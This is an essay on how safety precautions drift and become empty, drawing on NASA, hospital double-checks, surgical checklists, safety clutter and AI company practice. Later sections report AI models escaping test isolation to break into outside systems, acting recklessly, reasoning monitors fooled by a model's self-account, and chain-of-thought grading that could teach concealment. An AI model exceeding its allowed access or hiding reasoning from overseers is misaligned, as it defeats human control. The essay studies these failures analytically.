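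People constantly try small changes to the way they work. Managers favour changes that save money and staff favour changes that save effort, so working practices move away from the boundaries of financial failure and excessive workload and towards the boundary where accidents happen. People know roughly where the first two boundaries are, because they see the accounts every month and feel tired every evening. They often can't locate the accident boundary until they cross it, and it moves, for example when the organisation introduces new technology. Working practices can therefore reach it without anyone wanting an accident or even being careless.

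Fire doors are heavy and slow people down, so staff wedge them open, which makes no difference until there is a fire. The cruise ship Costa Concordia is a much more serious example. In 2012 its captain steered close to an Italian island to "salute" the inhabitants, and the ship struck the coast, killing 32 people. Such salutes were common. According to a criminal suit, the company's directors promoted them as marketing, and the island's mayor had written to thank one of the company's captains for the spectacle.

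These people departed from the safe procedure, while people at NASA mostly followed theirs but changed what they would accept. The pressures were similar, though. When NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, its evaluators had ranked the company last of four bidders on design, development and verification. Thiokol was the cheapest, and the officials who chose it wrote that cost mattered more than any other factor.

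The shuttle programme repeated the pattern before it lost Columbia. Insulating foam was not supposed to come off the external fuel tank, but investigators found that it had done so on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. Months before the accident, it downgraded foam loss from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item", as Sedlar and colleagues report. In January 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing another crew of seven. Vaughan took part in the investigation, and at a NASA lunch afterwards a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

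Sedlar and colleagues also describe research by Dillon and others that counted the anomalies NASA reported on each mission. The number fell over time before both disasters. Dillon's group thinks people had stopped reporting familiar problems. The fall could also mean that engineers were fixing things, but we know that the foam problem was still there.

### How often does drift end in disaster?

Challenger and Columbia became famous because they ended badly. Nobody spends nine years studying a programme that relaxed its standards and was fine.

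It is very hard to judge how dangerous drift is by investigating only accidents. Suppose 800 of 1,000 chemical plants have drifted away from their written procedures, and every plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident whether it has drifted or not. We should expect ten accidents, eight of them at plants that had drifted. Investigators who visit only those ten plants may well blame drift, although by assumption it caused none of the accidents. To learn anything about the danger, they would also have to visit the other 990.

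The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has made this criticism for years. He argues that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, and that investigators who already know the outcome will always find some. Erik Hollnagel goes further and calls the normal direction of drift "drift to success", because people who adapt a clumsy procedure are usually learning how to do the job. Nurses and train drivers who followed every rule exactly might get very little done.

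Research hasn't settled the matter. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries and found 33 papers that met their criteria. They classify 13 of these as conceptual articles, with no new data. Many of the others start from an accident or a malpractice claim, so they have the same problem as the shuttle cases. They did not grade the quality of the studies, because the usual grading tools don't apply to conceptual work. According to one of the papers, on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets.

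The Challenger case is partly protected against the charge of hindsight because Ray identified the faulty joint in 1977, more than eight years before it failed. Still, a project as complicated as the shuttle must have produced many memos raising concerns, and few people have reason to look up the ones about parts that held. Columbia is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same agency was flying the same kind of vehicle under similar pressures.

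Vaughan told Davies in 1996 that her idea "applies across the board", from NASA down to families. Her evidence can't support a claim that broad, at least if it is about how often drift does harm. Her more recent reflections in Columbia Magazine make the engineers' position look more difficult. They could not monitor the O-rings during a flight, so they had to wait for the boosters to come back before they could work out what had gone wrong and try to fix it. Their fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept returning. To the engineers, this looked like learning from experience, and in part it was.

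Her account is therefore best read as an explanation of how a careful organisation can end up with standards it would never have agreed to, though it doesn't estimate how likely this is. Even without knowing the odds, an organisation can take the easy precaution of keeping its first standard on file and comparing each new exception with that standard as well as with the last exception.

### When competitors become the standard

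NASA measured each flight against its earlier ones. An AI company can also measure its models against its rivals' models, and then its standard can change because of what a rival does.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. High and Critical are the two levels at which the framework requires extra safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

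The framework's full text attaches conditions to this adjustment. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer's release has happened, judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

The argument for the clause is reasonable. A safeguard makes the world safer only if it withholds help that people could not get elsewhere. If a rival has released an unguarded model that will explain how to attack a power grid, an attacker turned away by OpenAI will use that model instead. OpenAI's strict filters would then keep blocking legitimate security researchers while preventing few attacks. Keeping a precaution after it has stopped doing much is close to ritual.

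Critics saw the clause as an invitation to lower standards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought it showed that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Other experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories. Marcus and Tegmark were mostly talking about motives, which outsiders can't inspect. A more useful objection is that standards could fall even if every company is honest, because several companies reason in the same way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They warned that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several of the frameworks do, could let the whole industry weaken its standards together.

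Suppose one careless developer's model creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Five safer companies are each considering whether to relax their own safeguards, which would add 0.2 percentage points per company. The first company compares its 0.2 points with the existing 2 per cent and finds an increase of a tenth, which it might not consider meaningful. After it relaxes its safeguards, the second starts from 2.2 per cent. By the time the fifth company decides, the risk is 2.8 per cent, so the same 0.2 points are an increase of only a fourteenth. Once all five have relaxed their safeguards, the risk is 3 per cent, which is 50 per cent higher than when they started, yet each can truthfully say that it is still safer than the careless developer.

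The numbers are invented, but the O-ring reviews followed the same pattern. Each decision starts from the result of the previous one, and the later steps look smaller than the earlier ones. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum, but the least careful company determines how high that minimum is.

The requirement to announce any adjustment improves on NASA's position, because outsiders could object before the next step. It may not be enough by itself, since NASA also recorded its decisions to accept O-ring damage, and the people who read the records still mostly compared each flight with the one before. The framework also allows OpenAI's internal safety advisers to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It does not repeat the clause's conditions there,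 although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, redacted or summarised where necessary.

A fixed limit would make this kind of slippage easier to see. Partly for that reason, Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. None of the twelve scored as much as 25 per cent on defining such a limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, partly defines one. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and those figures don't depend on what rivals do. How much of that risk is acceptable is still a matter of judgement.

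In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was proposing industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If every developer accepted the same limit, none could cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own. But that would require agreement from the least careful developer, which has the least reason to accept a limit.

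## How can a precaution be carried out and still not protect?

Even if every AI developer accepted the same fixed limit and none ever relaxed it, the limit could protect nobody. Staff might fill in the test reports without running the tests, or run the tests faithfully and learn nothing about the danger.

Sociologists use the term decoupling for gaps between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because other people expect them to. A hospital or school earns trust and money by having the expected procedures, whether or not they work, and looks negligent without them. But a general rule often suits the daily work badly. Dropping the rule would lose the organisation support, and following it to the letter would harm the work, so the organisation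 keeps the rule on paper and lets staff do the job in their own way.

This arrangement lasts only while nobody examines it closely, so managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and count activity instead of results. Meyer and Rowan wrote, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Inspection becomes a ceremony, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. People assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and they are often right.

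Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the widest gaps where results are hardest to judge. A baker can't keep up an empty routine for long, because customers taste the bread. A precaution adopted ahead of need is much harder to judge, since it may have no visible result for years. But Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and examples, not measurements, so we need other evidence to find out how wide the gaps are.

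Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) divides decoupling into two forms. In the first, practice does not match policy, as when a factory requires weekly fire alarm tests and nobody does them. In the second, practice matches policy but does not achieve its purpose, as when someone tests the alarm every week and it rings, but the workers can't hear it over the machines. Bromley and Powell think this second form, a gap between means and ends, has become the more common and more important of the two, because organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies require. They expect organisations that monitor such activities to grow more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main work.

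An inspector who checks only whether staff follow the rule will catch a factory that skips its alarm tests but pass one that performs them with an inaudible alarm. Stricter enforcement will make the second factory's tests more punctual, but it won't make the alarm audible.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The second nurse is most useful if she works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Suppose each nurse misses one wrong dose in 20. If they check independently, they will both miss one in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). If the first nurse announces her answer and the second then misses half of the wrong doses that the first missed, they will both miss one in 40. If the second nurse always agrees with the first, they will both miss one in 20, the same as if the first nurse had checked alone.

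In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) describe how observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for about 94 per cent of these. But only 36 of the checks were independent, covering 1 per cent of the doses that required one. The other 3,296 were "primed", meaning that the first nurse had told the second something that could influence her. Errors after primed checks were about as common and as serious as when one nurse checked alone. At an average of 6.4 minutes each, the primed checks would have taken about 350 hours.

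The comparison is limited because nurses skipped or did not finish the required check for only 231 doses, a small group to compare with 3,296, and they may have skipped it when the dose was simple. Still, if the primed checks had caught most errors, the observers should have seen a clear difference.

Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. A plausible reason is that a nurse who asks for a second opinion usually has a doubt, so both nurses look properly. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

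Other research on double-checking is limited. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Nurses' reported adherence ranged from 52 to 97 per cent, and only three of the studies stated whether they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. So we can't tell from most of this research whether independent checks fail or nurses hardly ever do them.

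Some evidence favours double-checking. In *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the drug. But the audit covered only cases where an error had occurred, so it could not measure how many errors the checks prevented.

Staff may have reasons for treating a double-check as a formality. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a simulation with planted mistakes. The typical participant spotted or avoided six of eight hazards but performed only one of the seven steps of the double-check. People who get most things right without a check will find it hard to believe they need one. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the barriers, lists low perceived risk along with practical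 problems such as interruptions and having no second nurse available.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team is meant to stop three times (before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room) and go through a short list aloud, including the patient's identity, allergies and expected blood loss.

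In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on a surgical checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals across Ontario then adopted checklists, and in 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported on about 109,000 operations before the change and 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

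The 2009 estimate was probably too high. The study had no control group, so the effects of any other improvements at those hospitals would have been credited to the checklist. The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose only from 34 to 57 per cent, which seems a modest change to have nearly halved the death rate. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, so they had less to gain, and the data did not rule out a reduction in deaths of up to a fifth.

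Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, gave a simpler explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because surgical teams had not really used it. Ontario's hospitals had reported using it in more than 90 per cent of operations, but they were reporting on themselves.

At a Copenhagen hospital, records of surgical safety checks differed widely from what staff did. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. Staff had recorded 89 per cent of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed that they completed only 47 per cent. They skipped the checklist's final stop in nine operations, although the records showed it as done in 93 per cent of all 45.

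Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed a nurse who silently checked the patient's wristband. But the staff had agreed in writing to be filmed, and people who know they are on camera are probably at least as careful as usual. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, shown only on a computer screen, and one nurse was responsible for ticking them all. The typical team took about 40 seconds to get through the eight items due before the first cut.

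Other hospitals have similar gaps. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospitals in the state described the checklist as standard practice, but trained observers found compliance inadequate, based on 854 observations at ten of them. In another gynaecology department, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in 93 per cent of patients' charts, but every item was ticked in only 22 per cent.

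How thoroughly a team uses the checklist seems to matter. The same study cites research by Van Klei and colleagues, in which the odds of death were 56 per cent lower with a completed checklist (an odds ratio of 0.44) but no lower with an incomplete one (1.09). Some of that difference must come from the patients. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death has less time for the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die either way. But some of the difference probably comes from the checks themselves.

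A precaution is also easier to keep up when it is attached to an event that can't go ahead without it. An Australian study that the gynaecology researchers cite found that teams used the checklist at the start of 99 per cent of operations and at the end of 2 per cent. The early checks come just before something everyone is waiting for, such as the first cut. The last one has to happen at some point before the surgeons leave, when people are already tidying up or thinking about the next patient.

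In the successful cases from both nursing and surgery, someone examined the patient or the drug without already knowing what they would find, and could still stop what was about to happen. A ticked box or a second signature is only weak evidence that anyone did this.

### Why auditors end up checking paperwork

Before the video study, the Copenhagen hospital knew how its teams used the checklist only from the ticks in the electronic record. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that modern auditing tends to rely on records in the same way. An auditor can't watch every operation or count every box in a warehouse, so he checks whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own work and whether that system produces records. The organisation learns what he looks for and produces more of it. It can then do very well in the audit even though nobody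 from outside has examined the work.

Power also noticed that failed audits rarely discredit auditing itself. When a company collapses soon after its auditors approved its accounts, people blame those auditors and usually demand more audits.

Paper checks take little work and cover every operation. Three researchers had to watch hours of video to assess 45 operations, and no hospital could do that for every patient. But a hospital could watch 45 operations a year and use them to work out how far to trust its other records. If the records show 89 per cent and the video shows 47, the manager at least knows that the teams recorded nearly twice as much checking as they did.

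People can make the same mistake with AI companies' safety frameworks. An auditor can easily confirm that a company published a framework, ran its tests on schedule and sent a report to the board. Finding out whether the tests would have detected a dangerous ability takes far more skill and access.

### Plans for disasters nobody has handled

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans that are even harder to check, because they describe events that have never happened or that nobody has managed well. He called them fantasy documents. His examples included plans for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station, surviving a nuclear war and cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea. The planners often had no relevant experience, so they reasoned from something more familiar, for example by treating a huge spill in open water as a larger version of a small spill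 in a harbour. Clarke thought the plans mainly served to persuade other people, and sometimes the planners, that the organisation had the danger under control, though he did not accuse most of the planners of lying.

BP had an oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico when its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010. The company had told regulators that it could remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day by skimming. Over the first eleven weeks of the spill, skimming recovered fewer than 900 barrels a day on average, less than a five-hundredth of that amount. The estimate came from adding up the capacity of the available equipment and applying a standard discount. It was not based on results from a real spill of that size, where much of the oil is too deep, too thin or too scattered for a skimmer to collect.

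Nobody seems to have read the plan very carefully either. BP listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, and named as a contact a turtle expert who had died several years earlier. The regulator approved the plan anyway. At a hearing that June, members of Congress pointed out that other big oil companies had walruses in their Gulf plans too. This fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organisations in the same industry would have similar formal structures however differently they worked.

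A plan that lists the right animals can still fail, but because this one listed the wrong animals, even an outsider can tell that no one who knew the Gulf had tried to use it.

Even a good plan needs people who can carry it out, and people lose emergency skills quickly. In a 2012 review of studies of health workers trained to resuscitate adults, Yang and colleagues found that both knowledge and skill declined within six months to a year, and that skill declined faster. A written quiz would therefore make staff look readier than they are. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which covered many kinds of task, found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that the loss was large after a year.

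For an AI company, the equivalent might be halting a training run at short notice or shutting down thousands of agents at once. Staff who have only read the procedure may not know who can authorize this at three in the morning, or which other systems will fail as a result.

### Isolation that nobody had confirmed

AI companies test their models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into practice targets, usually with the models' normal safeguards turned off. The main precaution is to isolate the test from the internet. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that models in such tests had reached real outside systems.

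OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had escaped its test environment and got into Hugging Face, and in the same statement described the environment as "highly isolated". The company had set up a real barrier, but the models got past it. In Bromley and Powell's terms, OpenAI had followed the policy, but the policy did not achieve its purpose.

OpenAI had people and software watching. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced that activity to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face came in July.

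OpenAI took about a week to learn what its models had done. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

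It is easy to judge the staff who were on call in June too harshly. They may have seen dozens of alerts that came to nothing, and Axios quotes OpenAI's view that the early signals stand out with "the benefit of hindsight". But if the only justification for running a test without safeguards is that the models can't get out, any sign that they are getting out removes that justification. If a rule had stopped the test automatically at such a sign, the people on call would not have had to judge how serious it was.

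Anthropic's failure was simpler, because practice never matched policy. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither company knew. The earliest case Anthropic initially found dated from April, and nobody noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed either.

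Nobody seems to have verified the isolation directly. A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

Sampling was a poor way to find this problem. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs without error would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 50 per cent chance, they would have had to read about 15,000. An engineer who tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before testing began could have found the open connection in minutes. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify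 that the environment is isolated before every test, and says it does the same.

The first search also missed a set of records. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside testing group, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic corrected its explanation of the incidents as well as its count. In July, it attributed them mostly to operational mistakes, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. One type of monitor it tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's account, much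 as an auditor might wrongly trust the ticks in a surgical record.

A weaker model might never have found an open connection, or might have found one but been unable to do damage with it. So the first models to really test the isolation were strong enough to cause harm.

### A training rule broken by accident

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This check is useful only as long as the reasoning reveals misbehaviour when it occurs. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's many attempts at a task, and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. If the grader has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore has a rule against directly grading the chain of thought.

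In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken this rule by accident. The error affected several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The models showed no obvious ill effects that might have revealed the error, and OpenAI found it only when it built an automated system to look for it. Until then, the company seems to have relied on its engineers to set up each training run correctly.

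OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also let an outside group, Redwood Research, read a draft. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis and says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the error would otherwise have caused.

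The training could still have suppressed rare statements. The faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts in the affected training. Suppose the model had revealed a desire for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader had marked it down each time. That would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements. But training runs are so large that this might still teach the model to stop mentioning the subject, and developers would lose a warning without ever knowing it. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

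Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought in training to the scoring system. The error affected three models, including Claude Mythos, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error had affected one of those models, Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found that error.

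Some of that work came later, in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, partly to make accidental grading of this kind less likely. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems such as being broken or easy to cheat on, and put them back only after someone had fixed them. Automated checks still depend on the people who receive the results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

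## What do staff do with a measure they think premature?

In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), the safety researcher David Provan describes a mine where workers had to fill in a card before each job, noting any hazards they saw. Managers told him the system was going well because everybody filled in the cards. He suggested reading some, and they went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, of which two named a hazard.

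The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine, and had put the job off. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job couldn't wait, so the worker did it anyway and then ticked the boxes to show that everything was fine.

Some workers who left a card blank had probably checked for hazards, fixed a loose cable and seen no point in writing it down. But the managers could not tell them from the workers who, as Provan puts it, fill in a week's cards over a couple of beers on a Sunday afternoon and leave only the date and time to add.

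Staff who think a measure is pointless can tick the box without doing the work, which takes a few seconds and avoids the argument with a manager that refusing would cause. Safety researchers call this surface compliance. It is especially tempting when the danger does not exist yet, because anyone who skips the work is right, for now, that nothing will happen.

### How safety work piles up

Rae, Provan, Dekker and a colleague introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018. Their paper was mainly theoretical, though it also drew on organisations they had studied. They traced clutter to duplication, generalisation and over-specification, and later research on building sites has found many examples.

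Duplication means that several activities do the same job. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues report that one supervisor described a crew that was warned about heat in three meetings on the same day for the same task.

Generalisation means applying a rule where it doesn't belong, for example by making office staff follow procedures meant for high-risk field work. Provan describes companies that required permits for dangerous jobs, thought this worked, and extended permits to every job. Their workers had to complete five or ten times as many permits, became very quick at it, and stopped thinking differently about the fifth of jobs that were dangerous.

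Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a long procedure. Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies for *Decluttering Safety* (2025). One union representative complained of 32-page instructions for doing a job safely, and said that after the first few pages he struggled to remember what he had read. An employers' representative said that because nobody read the long documents, companies added a short card covering the same hazards but kept the long documents too.

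Rae's group argued that clutter accumulates because adding a measure is much easier than removing one. Accidents, audits and routine safety meetings give people reasons to add measures, but hardly anything prompts them to remove any. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Shire, one of the group's researchers, said that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, but all demanded strong evidence before removing one.

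Part of the reason is fear of blame. Managers will have to explain dropping a check if an accident soon follows, but nobody will ask them to justify keeping a useless one. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies hold on to old procedures for this reason. Provan found a company that still made drivers file a written journey plan after it had fitted their vehicles with trackers that showed staff where every vehicle was around the clock. When he asked why, the staff discussed it and decided they probably didn't need the form any more.

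Useless safety measures waste time, and Provan thinks that workers who see a lot of them come to assume that all safety measures are useless. One contractor told Lim and colleagues about having to choose between waiting two days for a form to come back and doing the job without it in half an hour, and said, "if I don't get caught, I don't get caught". Another said that in some weeks he spent about 70 per cent of his time on administration and 30 per cent on site, looking at what was going on.

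Whether clutter causes accidents is less clear. Lim and colleagues relied on interviews about clutter, and people who are fed up with paperwork readily agree to those. Raheemy and colleagues also watched the work, spending about 200 hours on 11 building sites, but they did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries. Provan, who argues that clutter makes organisations less safe, runs a safety consultancy. According to Lim and colleagues, nobody has tested what happens when a company removes the supposed clutter.

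That gap matters for precautions adopted ahead of need, because a clear-out could easily remove them. Shire suggests asking workers what would happen if each activity stopped. If the danger is three years off, nothing would happen this year. An early precaution doesn't make today's work any safer, so on a strict reading it counts as clutter until the danger arrives. Workers can't easily tell it from a measure whose danger has passed.

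Provan's own questions suit early precautions better. He asks what a measure is meant to contribute, how anyone knows it does, and whether everyone involved agrees. A company can answer the second with a staged test, even when the danger is absent.

Companies can also fix a good deal of clutter without dropping the measure. Raheemy and colleagues found that people usually objected to how a company carried out an activity rather than to the activity itself. Their examples include an online hazard form that took 45 minutes, a permit that needed four signatures when only one of the departments had relevant oversight, and a safety talk held in a trailer long before the work began. Someone who calls a precaution premature may be objecting to how long it takes. It helps to find out, because shortening a form is much easier than persuading someone that the precaution will be needed.

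### Who gets the credit?

People also neglect precautions they believe in. Repenning and Sterman took the title of their 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company. They had carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies so often fail to adopt methods that work.

In their model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how capable its process is. Maintenance, training and documentation keep the process capable, but they take hours away from production and their benefits come later. A team that skips them can produce more right away, but its capability slowly declines.

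Suppose a team spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on upkeep, then moves the upkeep hours to production. Its output immediately rises by 11 per cent (40/36). If the process loses 2 per cent of its capability each month, the team is still slightly ahead after five months, but after six it produces less than before the change (40/36 × 0.98^6 ≈ 0.98). It must then work harder to meet its targets, which leaves no time to restart the upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

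Dropping a precaution adopted ahead of need can save effort without visible harm until the danger arrives. A chemical plant that stops maintaining its pumps will soon have broken pumps, but an AI company that stops testing its models for dangerous abilities launches them faster and sees no loss, possibly for years.

Promotion makes this worse. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that his company rewarded heroes and that he had risen by delivering programmes in difficult circumstances. Over time, people like him fill the senior jobs and tend to favour others like themselves. Someone who prevented a crisis has nothing similar to point to, and may even seem to have had an easy year.

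Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from putting staff under pressure. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each employee. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and maintenance. The manager sees the six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking for all six hours, three times the real amount, so pushing harder seems the obvious next step.

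At one company, managers introduced a better process for developing products, but also demanded 50 per cent more output within two years and started many new projects. Engineers cut corners while appearing to follow the process. The managers blamed a lack of discipline, but one engineer thought the process was a good one and said, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it." Another company with similar trouble hired "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce its process. But tighter monitoring doesn't give staff more time, and it gives them another reason to hide their shortcuts. In one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid known faults, hoping somebody else's would come out first.

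Some companies have escaped the trap. In 1991, Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the leading chemical companies, yet its plants ran less of the time. A team built a game in which players ran a plant. Those who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise and output drop before both improved, so they learned in a few hours what would normally take months. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not.

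The plants that joined may already have had better managers, and company-wide job cuts later took people away from the work. But a case at a BP refinery in Ohio suggests that belief was part of the problem. After the refinery adopted the same game, a team stopped a waste of butane that cost $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000. Some of the team had known about the waste for eight years and knew how to fix it, but had believed they had no time for improvements.

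Pumps break often enough that a sceptic can see the benefit of maintaining them within a year or two. Staff who guard against a danger that hasn't arrived won't get that proof, so a company has to give them another reason to do the work.

### How Anthropic got its weapons filters into use

Anthropic faced this problem with its ASL-3 safeguards. It wanted its models to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with chemical or biological weapons. The fullest account of how it got staff to cooperate comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. He published it in February 2026, as Anthropic replaced that policy with one he had worked on. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he is far from neutral, but he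 is quite critical of the old policy and of some of what it led the company to do.

Anthropic's researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky thinks they made this a priority largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply, and update them whenever the researchers changed the filters. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. Because other companies also offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms, staff had to make sure those companies ran the same filters and followed the same basic rules.

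The people who had to do all this worked in different parts of the company, under different managers. Many had other priorities, and they had their own views about what was dangerous, so they might hold back. For example, an engineer whose job is to make a model fast and cheap will not welcome an extra filter, and someone who looks after a big customer would rather grant an exemption than have to tell the customer why it was refused.

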